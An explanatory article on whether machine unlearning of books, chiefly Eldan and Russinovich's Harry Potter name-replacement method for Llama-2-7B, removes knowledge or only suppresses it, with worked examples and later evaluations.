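# Does machine unlearning of books remove knowledge from language models or only suppress it?

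## What it would mean for a language model to unlearn a book

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained machine-learning model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Interest grew from about 2016, when engineers and policymakers wanted a way to apply the European Union's "right to be forgotten" to models that had already learned from a person's data (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). After large language models arrived, the aim widened from personal records to include whole books.

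*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make a language model unlearn a book. The two Microsoft researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, to continue the Harry Potter novels as though their distinctive names were ordinary ones. Before this training, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Afterwards, it continued with "a talking cat and a dragon". The new answer doesn't show whether the friends' names are gone from the model or are still there but no longer produced for this prompt.

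### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The user's starting text is called the prompt. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the original Llama-2-7B chat model gave a probability of about 22% to "magic", 17% to "at" and 9% to "the".

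The scores depend on the model's weights, in this case about seven billion numbers. As it turns a prompt into a prediction, the model also computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its internal or hidden states. Training sets the weights. A program runs text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next in the text, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest training run, over an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter run on selected text.

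No group of weights in a language model is labelled "Harry Potter", and Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find a single training example in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. "Know" and "forget" are therefore shorthand for which continuations a model makes more likely and what people can extract from it.

### What models hold of books, and who objects

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, though lawyers dispute whether that right applies to trained models. The motive for unlearning books is mostly copyright. Authors have sued AI companies in dozens of cases, and the companies tend to reply that a model contains only statistical correlations and no copies of anyone's work.

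Measurements don't fully support either side. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as memorization. In a novel published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near this seemingly low threshold.

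Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some of them almost whole. Passages that passed the threshold covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help from the researchers at the chapter breaks, the model regenerated all 304 pages nearly word for word. Smaller models generally memorize less, and Llama-2-7B has a tenth as many weights, so it probably had far less of the novels' wording to lose.

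Commercial models hold long stretches of books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 and measured how much of the first Harry Potter book they could extract in long, nearly exact passages. They extracted 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Most of the experiments on other books yielded 10% or less. GPT-4.1's figure was low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that such a refusal does not show that the later chapters are missing from the model.

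The difference matters in court. By January 2026, two American courts had held that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. A German court had ruled that a model's outputs and the text memorized in its weights can both be infringing copies, but that decision was under appeal. If it stands, a model that no longer recites a book but still has the text in its weights could still contain an infringing copy.

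### Retraining, and the cheap substitute

The forget set is the text that a model should unlearn, and the retain set is the text whose content it should keep. Exact unlearning means discarding the original model and training a new one in the same way on all the original training data except the forget set. The forget set cannot have influenced the weights of this retrained model, because the model was never trained on it.

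The obstacle to retraining is the amount of computation it requires. Pretraining Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, or about 21 years on a single graphics processor (GPU). Eldan and Russinovich report that their fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, though they also describe it as roughly half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. A company that chose to retrain would have to do so again for each new request, unless it handled requests in batches. Some procedures organize the original training so that a later deletion requires repeating only part of the work, with the same guarantee as full retraining, but a developer has to adopt them before training starts.

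A short fine-tune of this kind is approximate unlearning. It starts from weights that the forget set has already shaped and is meant to move them to those that retraining would have produced, or at least to weights that make the model behave similarly, but success is not guaranteed. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data, so they could not have built the retrained model for comparison even with enough money.

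### Wording, content and trace

A model can keep three separate things from a book, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning methods, tests for each. The first is verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce the wording. The second is knowledge memorization, the ability to answer questions about the content, such as who the characters are, what happens and where. The third is a statistical trace. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text they were not trained on, so an outsider can sometimes compare the two and tell that a document was in the training data, even when the model will not quote or discuss it.

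People who ask for unlearning may want to remove a book's wording, the knowledge of its contents, or the trace that it was in the training data, and a model can lose one of these without losing the others. American copyright law protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a publisher's complaint is mainly about wording. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) build their benchmark in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* on that distinction. In their view, a model that has properly stopped reciting the first Harry Potter book should still be able to say that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs. A patient whose records were used to train a medical model may care most about the trace, since membership in the data can itself reveal the illness. Eldan and Russinovich set out to erase the characters and the story along with the sentences, which is more than the copyright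 case strictly requires.

### What a model that never read the books would know

The standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the novels. That model still contains some knowledge of them, because its training data includes many online discussions of the books.

Most of a novel is ordinary language. Given "Ron and Hermione went", the original Llama-2-7B continued "to the Gryffindor common room, where they found Harry sitting". Apart from "Gryffindor" and "Harry", nothing in that continuation depends on training on Rowling's books. Eldan and Russinovich likewise observe that a model's success in predicting most of the novels' tokens reflects its grasp of English. An unlearning method that lowered the probability of every token in the forget set would damage the model's English as well as its knowledge of Harry Potter.

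The distinctive part of a book is spread across the internet. Jha and colleagues call this spread a work's corpus footprint. They traced the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" through one training corpus and found pieces in at least 147 documents. On the wider web, the same lines appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Books spread more through commentary and excerpts than through full copies, and popular books spread more than others. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better at filling in a missing name in a passage when passages from the same book appeared more often in web searches. The study suggests that a book's popularity explains both GPT-4's accuracy and the number of search results.

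Some models give a rough idea of what a model would retain of a book if it had trained only on secondary sources. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it completed four short passages. All were famous quotations that appear in many other places, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

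In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still complete passages deleted from their training data. This required retraining from scratch, which is usually too expensive. They trained fairly small models and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some shared shorter runs of words with other documents, and some followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having memorized the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

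The retrained model depends heavily on what the forget set includes, and researchers have made different choices for Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich trained on the novels plus about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them. Lee and colleagues put only the novels in the forget set and a Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set, so a model that loses the contents of the wiki fails their test.

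Their benchmark also shows what the target is in practice. They started with a model whose pretraining data did not contain the novels and fine-tuned it on the novels and the wiki together. This made a true comparison practical, because they only had to fine-tune another copy on the wiki alone. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones.

| Model | Reproducing the novels' text | Answering questions on the novels |
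|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on novels and wiki | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned on wiki only | 14.3 | 28.9 |

The lower row shows what perfect unlearning would look like. Its scores are above zero partly because common words overlap by chance and presumably partly because the model learned real knowledge from the wiki. Four of the eight unlearning methods in the benchmark reached zero in both columns, below what perfect unlearning would score, but the same four models then scored between 0 and 22.8 on questions about the wiki, where the original model had scored 66.9. These methods had broken a good part of the model, which is different from either cleanly removing the book or only suppressing it.

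### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the model holds no more knowledge of the forget set than the retrained model does, under any test. Suppression means that the model has stopped showing the knowledge on some prompts but still holds it in a recoverable form. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction and classify most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) goes further and conjectures that existing methods in general stop the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden states.

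Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a mathematical form. Suppose a model should unlearn the year in which the World Health Organization began, which is 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. With θ for the weights after the original training, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer, the condition is

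I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The condition suits facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. It is too strict for a famous novel, since even the retrained model would pick up the cupboard under the stairs from the fan wiki. For Harry Potter the fair requirement is that the unlearned weights reveal no more than the retrained ones.

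Nobody can calculate mutual information for billions of weights, so researchers look for observable consequences, such as the effect of rewording a question. Some phrasings will bring back knowledge that the model only suppresses, but if the knowledge is gone, no phrasing, language or added context should draw out more than it would from the retrained model.

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's hidden states. If the knowledge has been removed, the probe should do no better than it does on the retrained model. A higher score means that some knowledge remains. Failure to find any is weaker evidence, because the weights can contain knowledge that doesn't show in the states a particular probe reads. Deeb and Roger cite models where probes scored poorly but cleverly written prompts still extracted the information.

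Another test is to retrain the unlearned model briefly on related material. Suppressed knowledge should return quickly, including facts the new material never mentions, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would learn only what the new text contains. To avoid teaching the answers during retraining, Deeb and Roger use unlearned facts that can't be inferred from one another, split them at random into two groups, then train on one group and test on the other. A novel is harder to split this way because its characters and events are connected, so a few pages about Ron may be enough for a model to guess something about Hermione.

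All three tests are better at showing that knowledge remains than at showing that it was removed. If a test recovers an answer that a retrained model would not have given, the knowledge was still there, but failing to recover an answer doesn't rule out that another attempt would succeed.

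## How name replacement trains a model to forget a book

A method that skips retraining still needs a way to determine what the model should predict in place of what it learned from the book. Eldan and Russinovich first tried running the training in reverse on the novels, which doesn't specify a replacement. This worked badly, and the reasons they give for the failure explain most of their later choices.

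### Why penalizing correct predictions fails

Ordinary training minimizes a loss. For each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. If the programmer flips the sign of the loss, each training step makes the text's words less likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent, and Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that it had worked in some privacy-related settings.

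One problem with penalizing a model for predicting a book's words is that this damages its English. Given "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", anyone could supply "Harry" from the start of the sentence, without having read the book. Penalizing that word makes the model worse at continuing "my name is" but doesn't change its knowledge of the plot.

The reversed loss causes a different problem for tokens that do depend on the books. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all of its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". If the text continues with "Ron", the reversed loss lowers the logit of "Ron" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives "Ron". When p is close to 1, each step lowers the logit very little, so it takes many steps before "Ron" is no longer the most likely token, and then "Hermione" replaces it.

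Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives 60% to "Ron", 39% to "Hermione" and 1% to "a". This example changes the logits directly, whereas real training changes them through the weights. One step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Ron" by 1 minus its probability, or 0.4, and raises every other logit by that token's own probability, so 0.39 for "Hermione" and 0.01 for "a". The new probabilities are about 41%, 58% and 1%. Nearly all the probability that "Ron" lost went to "Hermione" rather than to the harmless "a".

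*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that, for a single prediction of this kind, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other token was already most likely. The effect grows as the penalized token becomes less likely, so continuing to penalize it doesn't help.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that training also goes wrong late in the run. By then p is near 0 and 1 − p is near 1, so the reversed loss pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. Forgetting improved briefly before the model collapsed and wrote gibberish. Their method, NPO, weakens the push as a token becomes unlikely, which delays the collapse considerably but doesn't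 fully solve the problem. The four methods that broke the model in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues were all versions of gradient ascent or NPO.

Lowering the probability of "Ron" is therefore not enough, because the model needs something sensible to predict instead. For each token in the forget set, Eldan and Russinovich wanted the generic prediction, which is what a model that had not trained on the Harry Potter books would have predicted at that point. They had no model retrained without the books, so they estimated the generic prediction from a model that had trained on them. They found two ways to do this, and each partly makes up for a weakness in the other.

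### The reinforced model

Training a model further on a text is easier than un-training it, so Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model on the forget set. The resulting "reinforced" model has learned the novels more thoroughly and produces details from them with very little prompting. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", although neither prompt mentions the books.

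The reinforced model is useful for comparison. If the extra training raised a token's logit, the token probably has something to do with Harry Potter. If the logit stayed put or fell, the token is probably ordinary English that would fit there anyway. The formula for the generic prediction is

v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline),

where each v is the list of logits for all possible next tokens, "baseline" means the original model, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Their first version of the formula had no ReLU and so also rewarded tokens whose logits had fallen. The version with it seemed to work better, and their explanation is that only the increases carry information about the books. They set α to 5.

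The table works through two made-up cases for a sentence that ends just before the name of one of Harry's friends.

| Token | Baseline logit | Reinforced, case A | Generic, case A | Reinforced, case B | Generic, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9 | 11 | −1 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Hermione | 8 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | −2 |
| a | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |

In case A, the extra training raised the logits of both names. The logit of "Ron" rose by 2, so the formula subtracts 5 × 2 from 9 and leaves −1. The logit of "Hermione" rose by 1.5 and ends at 0.5. The logit of "a" fell slightly, but the ReLU turns that decrease into zero, so "a" stays at 5 and now has the highest logit.

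Case B is one of the failures that Eldan and Russinovich describe. In their example, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office late and sets out to find somebody. The original model may favour "Ron", while the reinforced model, which captures the plot better, favours "Hermione". The formula lowers only the scores that rose in the reinforced model, so it lowers "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" at 9. As a result, the probability of "Ron", a name from the book, rises from about 72% to 98% among these three tokens.

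The other failure concerns prompts that name a main character, which matter most for checking whether a model has forgotten Harry Potter. The original model already assigns such high probability to the words that follow "Harry Potter's two best friends are" that further training hardly changes its prediction, so the formula subtracts almost nothing.

### Replacing the names

The second way to estimate the generic prediction is to keep the model from recognizing the book. A model with no knowledge of Harry Potter might continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art" or "at the local elementary school". The original model can produce similar continuations if an unknown name replaces Harry's in the prompt.

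Eldan and Russinovich showed GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to them. For each of these anchor terms, GPT-4 also had to suggest a substitute that would fit the passage without being unique to the books. Together, the answers formed a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Ron" became "Tom" and "Harry" became "Jon". Some entries are whole phrases, such as "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good", which became a promise to cause mischief.

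A program then cuts the forget set into blocks of 512 tokens and treats each block as follows.

1. It makes a copy of the block and swaps every anchor term in the copy for its substitute.
2. The original model reads the altered copy and computes logits for the next token at every position.
3. The reinforced model reads the unaltered block and does the same.
4. The program combines the two sets of logits with the formula above and takes the token with the highest result as the label for that position.
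5. It stores the unaltered block together with these labels.

Fine-tuning then teaches the original model to predict the labels from the unaltered block. Because the labels don't match the text, the model learns to continue passages containing "Harry", "Hermione" and "Hogwarts" as it would have continued a story about unfamiliar people and places.

In steps 2 and 3, the program has to track which token in the copy corresponds to each token in the block, because "Mystic Academy" may take up more or fewer tokens than "Hogwarts". The fortieth token of the block may correspond to the forty-third of the copy, for example. The program also has to account for the Llama 2 tokenizer's two ways of encoding "Harry", which depend on whether a space comes before it.

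One training block in the paper comes from the scene in which the friends search for a small gold cup. Where Hermione clutches at Ron, the label for "Ron" is "her". The label for "Harry" is "Jack", although the sample dictionary has "Jon". This can happen because the labels are the model's predictions, not dictionary entries. The label for "Ravenclaw" is "the", and where the characters point their wands, the label for "wands" is "gaze". Many of the other labels are ordinary continuations, so the model also trains on plain English, which it could not do with the reversed loss.

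The full procedure also fixes the two failures of the reinforced model, because the original model is now given the altered copy while the reinforced model is still given the real text. In case B, the original model might give "Ron" a logit of 2, "Hermione" 1 and "a" 5 when the text is about Jon and Tom. The reinforced model's logits are still 8.8, 10 and 4.8, so the formula yields −32 for "Ron", −44 for "Hermione" and 5 for "a". Both names fall far below "a", whichever of them the reinforced model ranks higher. Further training still adds little to a prediction that was already nearly certain, but this no longer matters because the comparison is now with predictions from text that doesn't contain Harry's name.

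The drawback is that the difference between the two sets of logits now includes every effect of the changed wording, even accidental ones, and α multiplies all the increases by five.

#### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Swapping names consistently in the copy makes the training inconsistent. Suppose that in the novel Harry walks up to someone and says "Hi, my name is Harry", and the copy changes both names to Jon. The model would then learn to read about Harry and write "Hi, my name is Jon". Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's stories inconsistent.

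Two changes to the training deal with repeated names. Once an anchor term has appeared in a block, the program leaves its later appearances out of the loss, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for repeating it. The program also lowers the logits of substitutes for terms that have already appeared, which makes "Jon" a less likely label once "Harry" has been mentioned. As a side effect of the first change, the training works against each name only where it first appears in a block. This is sensible because a model with no knowledge of the books could copy the later mentions from the earlier ones.

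Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, trace the problem to a missing step. They describe name replacement as a teacher model training a student model. The teacher is the original model, which reads the altered text, while the student reads the real text and learns to match the teacher's predictions. In their view, the names in those predictions should be changed back before the student learns from them, so that any probability on "Jon" goes to "Harry". The student would then learn to write about the same Harry with different facts attached, instead of switching to somebody called Jon.

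#### How close the labels come to a retrained model

The labels are a rough estimate of what a retrained model would predict. Renaming the characters leaves the plot in place, and an orphan with a scar who plays Skyball at Mystic Academy is still recognizable. If the original model associates the altered copy with the novels, its predictions will still draw on them. The subtraction should correct the predictions that most clearly do so.

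The labels can also contain less information about Harry than the predictions of a model retrained without the books. They are suited to a character nobody has written about, whereas a retrained model would still learn from secondary sources that Harry is a boy wizard.

This helps explain why the finished model, which researchers call the WHP model, makes things up. When asked "Who is Harry Potter?", it answers that he is a British actor, writer and director. In a blog post on their work, Eldan and Russinovich attribute this to Llama-2-7B, which often invents an answer when given an unfamiliar name. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the training also encourages invention by using the model's guesses about unfamiliar people as labels.

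### The training run

The forget set contains 2.1 million tokens from the novels and a million synthetic tokens. Eldan and Russinovich use the set twice, once to make the reinforced model and once for unlearning.

| Setting | Reinforced model | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The text's own next tokens | Generic predictions |
| Passes through the forget set | 3 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
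| Blocks per update | 128 | 128 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Both runs start from the original model, and the reinforced model is not used after the labels are generated.

The paper gives the length of the unlearning run as roughly 150 updates, which doesn't match its other settings. Each update uses 128 blocks of 512 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens, so one pass through 3.1 million tokens takes about 47 updates and two passes take about 95. The published results go up to 120 updates. The run is short by any of these figures, and its steps are small.

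Still, the effect on chosen prompts is large. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to about zero in 120 updates, while that of "the" rose to 57%. Another prompt is set in a Defense Against the Dark Arts class, where a boy feels his scar, and stops just before the scar's location. The original model assigned nearly all the probability to "forehead". After 120 updates, the probability was 62% for "hand" and 19% for the first piece of "forehead", which was still the second most likely continuation.

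Eldan and Russinovich also applied the method to Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights that Microsoft had trained on synthetic data alone. They first mixed the forget set into its training data so that it would have something to forget. They report only that the results resembled those for Llama 2. A comparison with the ordinary Phi-1.5 would have been useful, because that model had never trained on the forget set and would have been close to the retrained model that they lacked for Llama 2.

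### What each part contributes

Eldan and Russinovich tested the two parts separately. They judged forgetting mainly by Familiarity, their score for how much Harry Potter content a model adds when it continues a prompt.

With the reinforced model and no anchor terms, Familiarity never fell "by more than a factor of 0.3" at any setting tested, which probably means a drop of at most 30%. This version failed completely on simple prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends, as one would expect when there is nothing to subtract.

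Using anchor terms alone, with α set to zero, worked much better. After a search through the settings, this version matched the full method's Familiarity score but did worse on tests of general ability. The table gives the share of correct answers on seven common benchmarks, most of them on science, common sense and reading.

| Benchmark | Original model | Full method | Anchor terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
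| ARC-Challenge | 0.439 | 0.416 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.560 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.762 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.61 |

Most scores in the last two columns differ by one to three points, but the WinoGrande score drops by more than five. Each WinoGrande question asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing would score 0.5. The drop may be connected to the training method, which keeps changing people's names, though one result from one model is weak evidence for that.

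Replacing anchor terms therefore causes most of the forgetting, and adding the reinforced model achieves the same score with less damage. The paper doesn't explain why. The subtraction may make the labels differ more from the novels, so that gentler training is enough.

Lee and colleagues provide further evidence on the reinforced model by itself, because the procedure their benchmark calls "WHP" uses only this half of the method. It has no anchor terms and does not fine-tune the target model to unlearn. For each token, the software runs both the fine-tuned target model and a reinforced copy, then adjusts the target model's probabilities by a multiple of the difference between the two models' outputs. On the Harry Potter novels, the score for reproducing the text fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's. The score for answering questions fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, still nearly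 twice the retrained model's. The adjustment stopped the model from reciting the books but left nearly all of its knowledge of them in place.

This version is also a clear case of suppression. The target model's weights don't change, and turning off the subtraction restores everything the model knew about the book. Eldan and Russinovich did change the weights of the model they released, so a poor result for "WHP" in this benchmark is weak evidence about that model.

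### The link between Harry Potter and magic

A much quicker way to stop a model from connecting "Harry" with Hogwarts is to change the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. A programmer could overwrite the embedding of "Harry" with that of "Jon".

Eldan and Russinovich reject simply replacing the names throughout the training text because that would only relabel the knowledge. Someone could still recover everything the model knew by making the same replacements in the prompt and reversing them in the answer. They want the model to forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts". It may keep the name, the word "magic" and a general idea of boarding schools, as long as the name no longer leads to the other two. The training input therefore has to keep the original names, while the labels give different continuations.

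Liu and colleagues give this link a statistical meaning. They use the example of a sentence about a nineteenth-century German historian that begins "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in". The words "born in" should be followed by a place or a year, but the particular town depends on facts about the man. Statisticians would call those facts a confounder, a hidden factor that makes two things go together, here the opening of the sentence and its ending. To remove its influence, one can imagine that Wattenbach had been any of many other people and average the model's predictions over all of them. Swapping names is a practical way to do this, and the original method is the special case with only one other person.

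The argument against changing the embedding also gives a test for the WHP model. If other wording still leads the model to the story, the training has only broken the link from the original wording.

### What the training requires of the weights

In symbols, the fine-tuning minimizes

−Σ log p(gᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the real text and gᵢ is the generic label for position i. The sum runs over the positions that count towards the loss. Everything in it is a next-token probability in a context taken from the forget set. There is no term for what the weights contain, for the hidden states, or for the model's behaviour anywhere else.

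A model could achieve a low loss by losing the association between Harry and Hogwarts, or by keeping it and learning to recognize a Harry Potter passage and answer with generic words. The loss does not distinguish between the two, so once a model has learned the second, nothing in training pushes it toward the first. Eldan and Russinovich's description of the outcome fits the second rather well. They write that the text is erased from memory "whenever it is prompted with its context".

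How much this matters depends on how far the new behaviour spreads beyond the training contexts. Those contexts aren't limited to the novels, since about a third of the tokens come from the synthetic discussions and articles. The WHP model gives wrong answers to direct questions as well as to openings in the style of the books, so the forgetting isn't confined to storytelling. But it is incomplete. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model named "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributed it to an invented series about Harry Hex. It no longer linked Hogwarts to Harry Potter but still associated the name with magic schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that such remnants come from parts of the Harry Potter world that their forget set did not cover, such as merchandise and the theme park, but that explanation seems a poor fit for a school that appears throughout the novels.

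#### Does forgetting carry over to other kinds of text?

Work on other unlearning methods suggests that forgetting often carries over poorly from one question format to another. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people and then asked for the same facts in several formats. One method, which trained the model to refuse questions, cut the probability of the right answer by 58% for plain questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% for multiple choice.

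Gradient ascent is a closer comparison because, like name replacement, it trains on running text. It cut the probability by 49% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues point out that the training had lowered the probability of words such as "1947", Stephen King's year of birth, but not of the letter "A", which is all the model has to write when 1947 is option A. Name replacement also uses individual tokens as labels, so it could have the same weakness. But Ye and colleagues did not test name replacement, which, unlike gradient ascent, gives the model a new continuation to learn.

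The kind of text in the forget set also matters. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared excerpts from the Harry Potter novels with textbook-style chapters about Harry Potter written by GPT-4o-mini. The textbook chapters consistently gave the better balance between forgetting and general ability across three other unlearning methods and two models. This may partly be because they resemble the test, which used multiple-choice questions about the series that are closer in form to a textbook than to a novel. The result still suggests that the million synthetic tokens may have contributed more to the WHP model's forgetting than their number implies, though Eldan and Russinovich report no run without them.

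#### Changing how a fact is retrieved

There is also evidence that fine-tuning can make a model appear to forget a fact without changing the part of the model where the fact is stored. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, started from a common account of how these models hold facts. A language model is a stack of layers, and part of each layer works like a memory. This part contains many lists of numbers, called value vectors, which are the same for every prompt and are thought to hold the facts. For each prompt, the layer computes a coefficient for every value vector, multiplies each vector by its coefficient, and adds the results. A fact can therefore disappear from the output because either its value vector or that vector's coefficient has changed.

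They made Llama-2-7B chat, the model from which the WHP model was made, and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each. Then they put parts of the original models back into the unlearned ones and measured how far the old answers returned, on a scale where 1 means complete recovery. Restoring the value vectors left scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Restoring the coefficients together with the attention states, which carry information from one part of the text to another, raised it above 0.9.

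If restoring the old coefficients brings back the old answers while the unlearned model's own value vectors are in use, those vectors must still be nearly intact. The experiment doesn't show that a user could extract the facts, because the restored coefficients came from running the original model, which had already retrieved them. Hong and colleagues also tested two other methods, one that trains on preferred and rejected answers and one that builds on the reversed loss. Name replacement is likewise a short fine-tune that targets only the output, so the WHP model's value vectors could easily have stayed nearly intact too, but that needs testing on the model itself.

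### Books without a Hogwarts

Eldan and Russinovich doubt that the method would work as well on other texts. The Harry Potter novels are full of invented names and expressions, which makes it easy to find the words that tie a passage to the books. Non-fiction has far fewer. A history of the Second World War shares its names with thousands of other books, so replacing "Churchill" would affect what the model learned from all of them. Such a work may be distinctive for its argument or point of view, and Eldan and Russinovich are unsure whether the method could make a model unlearn something so abstract.

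Harry Potter may have been hard to unlearn in one respect. The web discusses the series so much that a slight hint in a prompt can set off a chain of associations. An obscure novel with peculiar names might be easier to unlearn, since the model would have fewer associations leading to it.

GPT-4 knew the Harry Potter books well, which may have helped it pick out the anchor terms for the dictionary and find good substitutes. It would not have this knowledge of an unpublished manuscript or a private archive. Eldan and Russinovich report that extraction still worked in preliminary experiments without such knowledge, though they give no figures. They also suggest looking for short sequences of words that are unusually frequent in the text, which would find "Quidditch" without any knowledge of the game. They left a proper study of this to later work.

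## Later versions of name replacement and the loss of related knowledge

Eldan and Russinovich warned that their method might make a model forget more than the novels, for example the Wikipedia article about them. They assumed that fine-tuning on the lost material would restore it but did not test this. Other researchers have since found that the WHP model knows less about several related subjects and invents facts about Harry Potter. A later version of name replacement prevents much of this invention, at least for short biographies.

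### What the WHP model lost besides the novels

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested for side effects in five subjects related to Harry Potter: English mythology, the making of the films, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. ChatGPT wrote 45 to 50 questions on each subject, and GPT-4 graded the answers with a version of Familiarity adapted to each. The WHP model scored lower than the original model on four subjects and the same on the fifth. The researchers single out the drops in English mythology and film production, so the score must also have fallen for two of the three fictional worlds.

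Some loss of related knowledge is legitimate. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore measures such losses against a retrained model. Retraining a language model without the Harry Potter novels might slightly reduce its knowledge of the films, but it should not reduce its knowledge of Tolkien or Oz.

The benchmarks that Eldan and Russinovich used were unlikely to reveal a loss of related knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) distinguishes the effects of unlearning on the forget set, on closely related text and on text about distant subjects. The benchmarks' science and common-sense questions belong to the last group, where the WHP model lost little. Unlearning tends to do more damage to closely related knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained items whose hidden states were most similar to those of the forget set lost the most after unlearning.

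Name replacement could easily cause this kind of damage. Its labels replace magical words with ordinary ones, such as "wands" with "gaze". Eldan and Russinovich trained only on the forget set, without passages from other fantasy books to keep the changes from spreading beyond the target books. In *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked the WHP model to compare magical competitions in fiction, and it produced only line breaks.

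### Invented facts

The WHP model gave many made-up answers besides the claim that Harry Potter is a British actor, and they contradict one another. Qu and colleagues asked it twice who wrote the series. One answer was the children's writer Michael Morpurgo. The other was that the series does not exist and that Rowling wrote the Harry Hole thrillers, which are by Jo Nesbø. The model described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* first as a mystery by Chris Moriarty about a thief and con artist, and then as a book by Mark P. Swift about a young detective. When the researchers asked how Sirius Black, James Potter and Lily Potter were related, two at a time, the model placed them in three different series, about Harry Snow, Harry R. Potter and Harry Ransom.

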